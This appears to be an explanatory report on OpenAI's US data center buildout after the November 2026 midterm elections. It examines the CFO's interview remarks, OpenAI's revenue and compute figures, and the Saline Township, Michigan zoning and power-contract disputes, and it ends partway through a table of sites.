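# OpenAI's data center expansion after the November 2026 midterm elections

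## What OpenAI's finance chief said, and when

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, develops and runs its products in data centers and plans to add many more of them in the United States. On 6 November 2026, three days after midterm elections in which opposition to data centers was a major issue, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would keep investing to meet customer demand. She said it would also continue raising capital and build relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need", meaning computing capacity. Reuters reported her remarks the same day in *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026).

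The interview came at the end of election week. Democrats won both houses of Congress on Tuesday 3 November, and by Thursday morning the live results beside ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) showed them with 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with two undecided. Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballots on data centers.

Technology shares fell on Thursday 5 November, in a slide that Reuters put at about $2.5 trillion for the US stock market. The same day, OpenAI published its National Community Compact, a list of promises to the places that will host its future campuses. ABC News published a story on the promises before nine in the morning in New York, before the stock exchange opened, so the Compact can hardly have been a response to that day's losses. OpenAI told Fortune that the work had taken months, which would mean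 it began before the vote two days earlier, and that it was already keeping a number of the pledges at its sites, as Gioino (2026) reported in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*.

Friar spoke to CNBC's Sara Eisen on the Friday. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *选举结果不改OpenAI扩张计划*, places the conversation at Citi's technology, media and telecommunications conference in Pebble Beach, California. Friar talked a good deal about customers and capital.

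### Data centers, gigawatts and hyperscalers

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies have used data centers for decades to store files and deliver web pages. An AI data center holds large numbers of chips that do simple arithmetic in parallel. Its operators use the chips to train models, which means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves, and to run the finished model each time a customer sends it a request. Both uses take a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat, so the chips need cooling.

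Friar has used "compute" in a broad sense. At a London symposium she said that "we all need more compute", and Goldman Sachs, which hosted the event, defined the term as chips, data centers and the other equipment behind AI models. This affects how to read the CNBC interview, because a company can get compute either by building its own campus or by renting machines in someone else's.

The industry sizes data centers by the electric power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or a billion watts, enough to run about a million microwave ovens at once. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, OpenAI put the peak capacity of the American power system at around 800 GW. The company's initial goal for its own program was 10 GW, a little over one percent of that. Before the election, OpenAI said that it and its partners were already evaluating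 sites beyond those first 10 GW.

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centers and rents out their computing capacity. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle are the usual examples. They are suppliers to OpenAI, and some of them also sell AI products that compete with OpenAI's.

Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer. A chief financial officer runs a company's budget, accounts and fundraising, speaks to investors about them, and can sign loans and contracts that bind the company, within limits set by the board. A campus costing tens of billions of dollars would ordinarily also need approval from the chief executive and the board. No OpenAI officer can commit a county to grant a permit, a utility to deliver power or an investor to provide money. Friar's remarks on television are evidence of what OpenAI's management intends, but they are not a contract with anyone.

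Interview remarks can change quickly, as Friar's did in November 2025. She told the Wall Street Journal that a federal guarantee could lower the cost of financing AI infrastructure. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal "backstop" for investment in chips, she answered "Exactly", according to Common Dreams, a news site. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how critics attacked the idea online almost at once. Within hours Friar had withdrawn the suggestion and said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Her 2025 remark suggested a request to the government that the company then disowned, so it is only partly comparable to her 2026 remarks, which restated a course that OpenAI had followed for years.

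### Friar's claims, one by one

Friar began by telling Eisen, "The demand for AI is real," and she called the opposite view "a losing argument". Reuters reported her supporting figures, chiefly growth of 70% in the third quarter over the second. She may well be right about demand, but voters were deciding what developers may build near them and on what terms. Gioino cited a poll in which more than 70% of Americans said they would oppose a data center planned near them, with rising power prices as the top reason. People who use ChatGPT every day can still vote against a data center nearby, so strong demand explains why OpenAI wants to build but doesn't show that a given town will allow it.

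She then turned to suppliers, saying that meeting demand "starts early with having built relationships with all of the hyperscalers". Landymore (2026) quotes this in *OpenAI Hears Voters’ Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers*, published by the technology site Futurism. It is probably the most informative thing she said about how the expansion could survive local opposition. If OpenAI rents capacity from several large companies with sites in many states, a ban in one county would disrupt it less than a company with a single campus there. This protection is partial because the hyperscalers face the same voters. Renting also weakens the promises OpenAI had made the day before. By Gioino's account, the pledge to pay for electricity and grid equipment applies to campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, so a town where it rents capacity cannot rely on that pledge.

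Friar said that meeting demand "will continue to mean that we raise capital". Reuters reported that she also pushed back against suggestions that OpenAI had scaled down its fundraising after the fall in AI shares. OpenAI spends far more than it takes in, and people familiar with its finances expect it to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI therefore has to keep raising money whatever the election result, and it has a strong reason to tell investors that the election has changed little.

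Only Friar's last claim was about the vote itself, and it was conditional. "If the midterm means more focus on data centers and communities," she said, then OpenAI would keep working to get into those communities and build trust. She was describing an existing effort, which fits the company's account of the Compact as a written version of things it already did. But some of the Compact's content was new. OpenAI had announced on the Thursday that it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when discussing future sites, and that it would let residents see construction plans.

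Friar spoke of relationships with communities as a way to get compute. She did not address, in any of the remarks that reporters published, what happens if building those relationships does not win a community's approval, such as when residents listen, come to trust the company and still vote no.

### No site, capacity, budget or date

In the published remarks, Friar did not name a site, give a capacity in gigawatts or a construction cost, or say by what year anything would open. She also did not say whether OpenAI would move, shrink or delay a project because of the vote.

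OpenAI has been much more specific about its campus in Effingham County, Georgia. TechRadar's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* lists the details the company has given: the name Project Camellia, an area of 1,400 acres, a capacity of 3.2 GW, a cost of $30 billion and construction in phases from 2028 to 2032. This plan is specific enough to check later, since OpenAI will have missed its target if the campus has no power in 2032.

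Company-wide figures also existed. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute during the year. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation to investors put the company's longer-run compute bill at $856 billion, compared with the roughly $600 billion it had spoken of in February. Few people at OpenAI would know these numbers better than its finance chief, but she may have had ordinary reasons for leaving them out, since television interviews are short and executives tend to be careful with forecasts while raising money. Without them, her statement provides no benchmark for judging the company. OpenAI could cancel a campus and rent the same capacity from a hyperscaler in another state, and her statement would still be accurate.

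### Her words and the headlines

Reuters's own summary was that OpenAI "will press ahead with its US data-center expansion plans". In the quotations that follow, Friar talks about investing, customer demand and the compute the company needs, but she does not say that existing plans are unchanged. The summary is fair, because a finance chief who says after such an election that she must keep investing is not announcing a retreat. It is slightly firmer than what she said, though, and readers who took it to mean that every planned campus was safe inferred more than she had said. TMTPost stayed closer to her words with "continue to invest in AI infrastructure", and put a question mark in its headline.

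Landymore, writing for Futurism, read the interview as a dismissal of the electorate. He wrote in his headline that OpenAI had heard the voters' rebuke and vowed to build more, and in the article he summed up Friar's attitude in his own words as "voters be damned". He also wrote that she seemed to regard the backlash as more or less a messaging problem. Her talk of trust allows that reading, but the previous day's Compact counts against it, because in it OpenAI made financial commitments to pay power costs and post guarantees.

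Landymore's simpler complaint, that Friar answered a question about the midterms by talking about customers, is better supported. His transcript quotes her as saying "that customer demand", where Reuters printed "customer demand", and the extra word suggests that demand was already the subject when the election came up. He contrasted her answer with an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Friar didn't dispute any of this. She treated the election as one more thing to manage in order to serve customers, which is a normal outlook for a finance chief but is also what annoyed Landymore.

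On the day of the interview, Gioino offered a third interpretation: voters had made construction more expensive without stopping it, and OpenAI was the first large AI company since the count to agree to pay more. This fits Friar's words better than Futurism's version, but it assumes that the towns would accept construction if paid enough.

### What Sam Altman said before and after

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged well before the vote that data centers were unpopular. "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," he told Time magazine in an interview that Fortune quoted in August. On 16 November, ten days after Friar's interview, he spoke about the subject again at a conference held by the news company Semafor in Menlo Park, California.

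Altman expected that data centers "will get built" but said the way the industry was building them and dealing with communities "is not working for people" (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres*). He and Friar both expected construction to continue, but they differed on how well it had gone so far. Friar had promised to keep doing the work with communities, while Altman said the present approach was not working. His forecast was also less specific than hers about who would build the data centers, and his next remark, "the ecosystem will adapt", spread the task over a whole industry.

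Altman then said that he had "a lot of sympathy" for people who do not want a data center in their community, and that the United States is a giant country with plenty of space. He came closer than Friar to saying what happens when a community refuses, which is that the developer goes somewhere else. But OpenAI's list of requirements for a site includes power, transmission lines, permits, workers, ready partners and community support as well as land, and empty land far from a town may have very few of these.

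Kitson also reported an estimate from Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about the industry. Ives now expects that a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 data centers planned in the country, or 80 to 100 projects, will not be built. Altman thought the trouble went beyond data centers, which he said are easy to point to because they give physical form to something broader. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people cures for cancer and cheaper products in exchange for their say over the future.

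## Why OpenAI says it needs more computing power

Friar's case for expansion starts from customer demand, which OpenAI needs chips to meet. A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips must run a long series of calculations for each one. A given set of chips can therefore produce only so many tokens in an hour. If customers want more, OpenAI has to slow its answers, limit how much each person may use, or turn business away. OpenAI sells some of its output by the token, so at any given price its capacity limits its sales. At the end of July 2026, it charged $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

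Training new models takes computing time too. Chips that are training the next model can't serve customers at the same time, but if OpenAI used every chip to serve customers, it would have no new model to sell them later. The company reduces this conflict by training on premium hardware and handling routine, high-volume requests on cheaper machines, though both kinds need buildings, power and money.

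OpenAI also has to order capacity years before it knows how many customers will use it, so its argument for building depends partly on a forecast, which can be too high or too low. Friar has acknowledged this: "At times, capacity leads usage. At other times, usage leads capacity." She says OpenAI limits the risk by committing money in stages as signs of demand appear and by keeping its contracts flexible.

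### Revenue per gigawatt, 2023 to 2025

Those remarks come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's website dated 18 January 2026 that also contains the company's main numerical evidence. Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", and gave compute and annualized revenue for three years. Annualized revenue, or the run rate, extends a short period's revenue to a full year, so a company that takes in $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion. The last column below shows her revenue figures divided by her compute figures.

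| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Compute grew 9.5-fold over the period, and revenue grew at least tenfold. If the ratio of revenue to compute still held, OpenAI's recent revenue run rate of about $50 billion a year would correspond to nearly 5 GW, and its initial goal of building 10 GW would correspond to about $100 billion a year.

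The ratio is approximate. A figure of 0.2 GW could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, which alone would put the 2023 ratio somewhere between $8 billion and $13 billion. The gigawatts also include power for machines that OpenAI used for training, which earned nothing at the time. If the share used for training changed from year to year, so did the revenue from each gigawatt that served customers.

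A larger problem is that the table doesn't show whether more compute led to more revenue or the reverse. Customers may have been waiting for capacity, in which case each new gigawatt allowed OpenAI to sell more. But OpenAI pays for compute with money from customers and from investors impressed by its sales, so revenue also leads to more compute. Friar herself describes both directions, saying that adoption brings in revenue and revenue funds the next round of compute. The table would look the same for a company that bought capacity in proportion to its expected sales. Better models could also have raised both compute and revenue by attracting investors and customers.

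Friar wrote that OpenAI firmly believes more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Better evidence would be utilization (the share of capacity in use), the number of customers turned away, or the change in sales after a new site opened. In July she listed utilization among the measures that guide OpenAI's investment but gave no figure for it.

By November she had also said that OpenAI's contract with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had limited its sales for reasons unrelated to computing capacity. She said the success of its rival Anthropic had shown her the value of selling through other companies' clouds. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, for the Chinese site DoNews, that she expects such deals to drive growth in 2027.

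Revenue per gigawatt also leaves out costs. A gigawatt that brings in $10 billion a year is profitable only if the machines, electricity, research and staff behind it cost less than that. If OpenAI spent two dollars for every dollar it took in and then doubled its computing power, revenue and spending, its revenue per gigawatt would stay the same but its loss would double.

### What grew by 70%

In the November interview, Friar said that demand from enterprise customers had doubled, in addition to the 70% growth. *OpenAI不惧中期选举风险 坚持推进数据中心扩张* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reported that the 70% was for OpenAI's "business" and that she took the numbers as a sign that people were really using AI and getting value from it.

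A company that grew 70% every quarter would be about 8.4 times its original size after a year (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7). OpenAI has grown much more slowly than that over a full year. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier. Its second-quarter growth was 18%, which would roughly double a company's size if sustained for a year.

The words "business" and "demand" are also vague. "Business" could mean revenue, the run rate, signed contracts or the number of tokens customers used. On 10 November, four days after the interview, OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $10 billion, up nearly 50% on the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

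The details Friar gave that week also point to growth of 50%. She said that enterprise revenue had doubled, consumer revenue had grown 20%, and each now made up half of the total. With a total of $10 billion, each was $5 billion, up from $2.5 billion for enterprise and about $4.2 billion for consumer in the second quarter. The second-quarter total was therefore about $6.7 billion, and an increase from that to $10 billion is growth of 50%.

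The 70% was probably growth in the run rate, which OpenAI put at about $50 billion at the end of September. Revenue of $10 billion in three months averages $40 billion a year, so if sales climbed steadily to a rate of $50 billion, they started the quarter at about $30 billion and rose 67%. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* gives a run rate of $40 billion in August, the middle of the quarter, which fits. The 20% rise from June to July that Friar described at a Goldman Sachs conference, reported in 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, also fits.

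On this reading, both percentages are correct, and Friar cited the larger one on television. Quarterly revenue is the better measure of how much OpenAI sold during the quarter, while the run rate better reflects the pace of sales at the end of it.

### Sales, users and losses since September

The growth then stopped. OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. The shortfall implies that OpenAI had hoped for around $62 billion. At 70% growth a quarter, the run rate would have passed $70 billion by the end of November.

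The Journal's sources attribute much of the flat period to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. It began a month before the election, so the vote cannot have started it, and none of the published explanations involves politics. But the flat period weakens Friar's evidence, because she was speaking in the sixth week of a new quarter and citing the previous quarter's growth. A finance chief would normally have had at least a rough figure for October by then, though one slow month is hard to distinguish from random variation.

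It also casts doubt on the claim that compute limits revenue. If customers held back because a model disappointed them, more machines to run it would not have brought in much more money. OpenAI could answer that it needs compute to train a better model. That is a reasonable argument for building, but it depends on future research succeeding, whereas Friar spoke of customers who were already there.

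In November Friar said OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers, so about one user in twelve pays for a subscription. Consumer revenue was $5 billion in the third quarter, or a little over $4 per weekly user. Free users take up computing time but bring in little money unless advertisers pay to reach them. OpenAI's advertising business had reached a run rate of $3 billion, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

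OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. 杨 (2026) reported in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* that its adjusted operating margin, which is operating profit or loss as a share of revenue, excluding certain costs, was −150% in the second quarter and −109% in the third. The third-quarter margin amounts to a loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion for "last quarter". Companies often exclude stock-based pay from adjusted figures, which may explain some of the gap.

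OpenAI's margin improved in the third quarter. In the second quarter, revenue of about $6.7 billion and a margin of −150% meant a loss of about $10 billion and costs of about $16.7 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose 50% while costs rose 25%, to about $20.9 billion. If that continued for long enough, OpenAI would become profitable. But the improvement depended on fast sales growth, and with flat sales and rising costs, the margin gets worse again. OpenAI has time to recover, since a source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

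### When cheaper AI needs more compute, and when it needs less

AI is quickly becoming cheaper, which might seem to make new data centers unnecessary. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

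In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) applied the "Jevons paradox" to AI. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. Similarly, a company that once had lawyers check a few contracts could have a model review all of them, and engineers could test more ideas.

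Whether she is right depends on how strongly customers respond to lower costs. Suppose customers run 100 jobs a day, each using one unit of compute. A new model then does the same job with 0.15 units.

- If customers now run 300 jobs, they need 45 units, and more than half of the machines stand idle.
- If they run about 667 jobs, they need 100 units, as before.
- If they run 1,000 jobs, they need 150 units, and OpenAI has to build.

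The need for compute rises only if use grows more than 6.7-fold, or more than 13-fold if costs fall 13-fold. That is unlikely for a fixed amount of work, since a firm with a thousand contracts has no more of them to review when the price falls. It is more plausible for work that nobody did at the old price, and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents may use far more tokens than a short chat. OpenAI reported in July that people send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, which is far less than 6.7-fold growth per person.

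The example also assumes that customers keep asking for the same quality. Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed score, and many customers switch to a stronger model when one appears. Their old tasks become cheap, but they may spend as much as before on harder ones. OpenAI can also use any machines it frees up to train larger models. The harder tasks and the extra training both push its need for compute back up.

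The price of a model can fall faster than the compute needed to run it. At the end of July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and in the same post Friar reported that better software had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%. At the new price, Luna would have to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. If the 20% saving were the only one and came entirely from using less compute, those tokens would take four times the compute, and revenue per unit of compute would fall to a quarter. Luna's costs had probably fallen for other reasons as well, so the true effect would be smaller. Still, price competition could end the steady $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt of the earlier years.

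More efficient chips also help by producing more tokens from the same electricity. On a public benchmark, Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own for running models, reached a higher peak output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. If customers wanted twice as many tokens and new chips produced twice as many per kilowatt, OpenAI could meet the demand by replacing the machines in its existing buildings, without extra gigawatts.

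The evidence so far mostly supports Friar. OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while AI was already getting much cheaper, though an unknown part of that growth was for training. Revenue then rose by nearly half in the quarter of the price cuts, and The Straits Times lists those cuts, new models and agents among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

OpenAI's flat revenue since September is harder to interpret. If prices were falling, customers could have been doing more work for the same money, and OpenAI's machines could have been busier than ever. The company would then still need more compute but have no extra revenue to pay for it.

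### Overstated or subsidized demand

One complaint critics make about OpenAI's demand is that its public numbers have been too high. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing sources familiar with its finances. Nine days later, the Financial Times cited documents from OpenAI's backers that put the figure close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. AI shares dropped on the news, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

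The $70 billion figure came from unnamed sources, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI misled anyone. But the way OpenAI calculates its run rate leaves room for error. According to Landymore, the company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent activity. Subscription revenue is fairly predictable, but a business that pays by the token can halve its usage the next month. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the run rate.

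The other complaint is that OpenAI attracts demand by charging too little. It lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, gives most of its users free access, and has cut prices sharply. Hu (2026) reported in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* that Friar also spoke in September of undercutting open-source rivals on cost. Some customers might leave if OpenAI charged enough to cover all its costs, and demand from those customers would be a poor reason to build a campus meant to run for decades.

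The losses alone do not prove this, because they include the cost of developing future models. OpenAI could profit on each answer it sells and still lose money overall. To settle the question, outsiders would need to see the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research, but OpenAI, as a private company, does not publish full accounts.

OpenAI has denied since at least the spring that demand is weak. After reports that it had missed internal targets, Friar said the company saw "a vertical wall of demand", though she would not claim that it had met every target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). In December a spokesperson told Forlini that the enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and that the economic potential of AI was still at a very early stage. These are fair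 points about growth, but they do not address the complaint about prices.

Anthropic's results support Friar's broader claim that demand for AI is real. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, up around 47% from the second quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently in the past, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI's customers can switch to a competitor's models far faster than OpenAI can build a data center. One of the early testers who criticized GPT-6.2 did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and Google's newest model has been gaining market share since late November. If enough customers switched, OpenAI would be paying for more computing capacity than it could use, though the United States might still need that capacity.

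## Where the data centers are and who builds them

Who would carry that surplus depends on who owns the buildings. Until this year, OpenAI left construction mainly to other companies. President Trump announced OpenAI's data center program, Stargate, in January 2025 with the company and its partners Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the investment firm MGX. The partners spoke of spending $500 billion, and OpenAI set a goal of 10 GW in the United States by 2029.

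Local governments competed for the first sites. According to *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025), more than 300 proposals came in from 30 states. The partners announced five winners in September 2025, fourteen months before the midterms. Finding a willing host has become harder since that announcement.

### From farmland to running chips

A developer looks for land and power at the same time, because land is of little use without a utility that can serve it. The developer buys the land, or an option on it, and asks the utility how much electricity it can deliver and by when. Neighbors often don't know about the project at this stage. In Effingham County, Georgia, years of land deals, zoning decisions and non-disclosure agreements preceded the public announcement, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without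 Public Input*.

Zoning rules set what an owner may build on each piece of land. To put a data center on farmland, a developer usually needs the elected board of the township or county to vote for a change. Local governments have the most power to refuse a project at this vote, because the board is making a political choice and doesn't have to find a fault in the plans. Land already zoned for industry may not need such a vote. OpenAI's Effingham site is in an industrial hub intended for warehouses, which helps explain why objections there have ended up in court.

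A planning commission then reviews the site plan, including roads, drainage and noise. It applies existing rules, so it can usually demand changes but can't easily reject a plan that complies. In October 2026, a commission near Detroit approved the plan for a 1 GW Google data center. *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) called the approval the last major permitting hurdle.

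Data centers can also need state approval. In Michigan, a utility commission rules on special contracts between utilities and data centers, and an environmental agency rules on damage to wetlands. A project with all its local permits can still fail if the state refuses the power contract.

The developer, the builder and the tenant are usually different companies. The developer signs up a tenant, borrows against the promised rent and hires a general contractor to put up the buildings with their power and cooling equipment. The tenant then installs the chips, which cost far more than the buildings. Bridge Michigan puts the cost of OpenAI's site in Saline Township, Michigan, at $16 billion for construction and development, plus $40 billion, more than 70% of the total, for Oracle to equip the buildings.

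A data center becomes harder to block as its developer spends more on it. In most states, a developer who holds valid permits and has done substantial work gains a "vested right" to finish under the old rules, so a new ban generally affects only later projects. Opponents can still ask a judge to cancel an approval on the grounds that officials broke the law in granting it, but they have to act quickly.

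### The dispute in Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people southwest of Ann Arbor. In 2025 Related Digital, an arm of the real estate firm Related Companies, wanted the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland so it could build a data center on 250 of them. The board voted four to one against the rezoning on 10 September. The township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it. Related Digital sued two days later.

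The developer accused the township of exclusionary zoning. A Michigan local government may not completely ban a legal and commercially viable type of development if it has a place for it and there is a "demonstrated need", according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). Saline Township had no industrial land, so its refusal could be seen as a total ban regardless of the board's reasons. Lawyers also warned that the developer might seek damages, and mentioned a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan. A judgment that size would have cost Saline Township about $22,000 per resident.

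The board voted on 1 October to settle, and the court entered the agreement on 15 October as a consent judgment. This has the force of a court order, so a later board cannot simply vote to leave it. Related Digital got permission to build. It promised $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects, accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels, and agreed not to expand.

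The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told Planet Detroit (2025) that the settlement was "the lesser of two evils". Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have asked for significantly more or refused to settle. He had a point about the money, since $14 million was 0.2% of the project's expected cost of $7 billion, which has since risen eightfold. But Lucas was right that the township would not have got these protections if it had lost in court.

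OpenAI's plan to use the site was announced after the settlement. WEMU's *OpenAI to be tenant of Saline Township data center* (2025) reports that reactions were mixed and that the township clerk, Kelly Marion, said the deal was likely the best available.

The project still needed power, and DTE Energy, the utility, had said that it might fall through unless the Michigan Public Service Commission approved the power contracts by 5 December. More than 800 people attended a virtual hearing that week, and the commission let the date pass, as WHMI's *Michigan Regulators Blow Past DTE Energy’s Data Center Deadline* (2025) reported. The commission gave conditional approval on 18 December, and the project went ahead. The deadline was evidently less firm than DTE had suggested, so the commission could probably have spent more time on the terms.

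Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the planned data center, tried to undo the settlement by asking to join the closed court case. She argued that the township had voted in secret, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The minutes suggested a closed session, but in February 2026 Judge Julia Owdziej denied her request because a video showed an open vote and because Haushalter had waited several months. The developers' lawyer told the court that by then they had paid DTE a nonrefundable $40 million and ordered $2 billion of specialized equipment. He argued that utilities, workers and lenders had relied on the settlement, Planet Detroit reported.

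Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, challenged the power contracts in April. She objects that the commission approved them without a contested case, a trial-like hearing in which her office could have examined the heavily redacted terms. The commission relied on a narrow exemption in state law, which Nessel says did not apply, partly because DTE admits in its own filings that the deal would raise the cost of service for certain customers. In August she filed her main brief, summarized in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026), asking the court to void the approval and order a full hearing. If she wins, the most likely result is tougher contract terms, though a long rehearing could also delay the power supply.

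The township had given up much of its freedom to bargain over taxes when it settled the zoning case, but in July it tried to limit Oracle's tax break. Oracle had asked for a 50% cut in property taxes for 12 years, based on a valuation of $43 billion. On 14 July the board granted the cut on only $4.8 billion, a figure from the settlement. The township attorney warned that this cap violated the agreement, according to Planet Detroit (2026), and three days later the trustees voted 5–0 to remove it. WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026) describes the crowd as mostly hostile.

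Another attorney, Ellis Boal, then asked the State Tax Commission to deny the tax break. The township's minutes record a required public hearing, but Boal says a video of the meeting proves it was never held, according to WEMU's *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center* (2026). In Haushalter's case, the minutes had been wrong, but the video helped the township.

Construction has continued throughout. On 1 June, Oracle (2026) announced that all the campus buildings were under construction and that the first of three data center buildings was nearly complete. Opponents were still protesting in late July. Braddock (2026) reported in *Saline River at center of permit request tied to Oracle* that the project needed a new permit involving the river at about the same time, so state regulators still had some influence over how the work was done.

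OpenAI has presented Saline as a cooperative project. Its *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) attributed the project's progress to work "in partnership with the community" and to Governor Gretchen Whitmer's help. This account omits the board's refusal and the lawsuit, and without the lawsuit the data center would probably not be there. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later said that companies would get approvals only "if you're actually doing right by these communities", according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). At Saline, the $10 million for a recreation center came months after the approval.

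Lucas blamed Saline Township's weak position largely on its lack of industrial land, and he thought other communities might be better able to resist. In July the city council of Wixom, also in Michigan, voted unanimously to keep its data center moratorium.

### Renting, leasing and owning

At Saline, OpenAI rents capacity from a hyperscaler, Oracle, which leases and operates a campus provided by Related Digital and its financial backers (Pitcock, 2025, *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*). The developer obtained the right to build, so OpenAI had no zoning case of its own. The developer and its lenders bear the construction risk, while Oracle pays for the lease and the equipment. If OpenAI could not pay what it owes under its contract, Oracle would have to find another customer for a very large number of chips. Microsoft also builds campuses for OpenAI, including one in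 Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.

SB Energy, an energy and data center developer, will build, own and operate OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available, according to OpenAI (2026). If a permit or power line is late, SB Energy will have money tied up and no rent coming in. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, has agreed to back part of the project with its credit, so it shares some of that risk. Once the buildings are ready, OpenAI takes on the risk that it will not need them for the full 20 years.

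The planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, comes closest to being OpenAI's own. eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026) describes it as the first data center for which OpenAI will lead the design and development. OpenAI has contracted directly with Georgia Power, for 25 years according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus*. As the developer, OpenAI must get the remaining approvals and face any lawsuits from angry residents. If it keeps the campus, it will bear the cost of delays and unused buildings, but it will have more control over the design and avoid paying a landlord's profit.

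OpenAI has not fully committed to owning the Effingham campus. In July 2026, it said it still had significant work to do on financing and the operating model (*Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, 2026). It could still bring in another owner or operator. Doing so could affect which promises apply, because the National Community Compact covers future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, though OpenAI has also made separate promises to the county.

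### The main US sites

The table combines OpenAI's announcements with reports on individual projects. OpenAI's January 2026 statement *Stargate Community* is the source for most of the partners listed for the older sites, but it gives no capacities or opening dates for those sites.

| Site | Capacity | Main partners | Latest known stage and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 600 MW in a 2025 expansion plan, on top of the original campus | Oracle | Operating; OpenAI has trained models there |
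| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Related Digital, Oracle, Walbridge (builder) | Under construction; completion in late 2027, operations in early 2028 |
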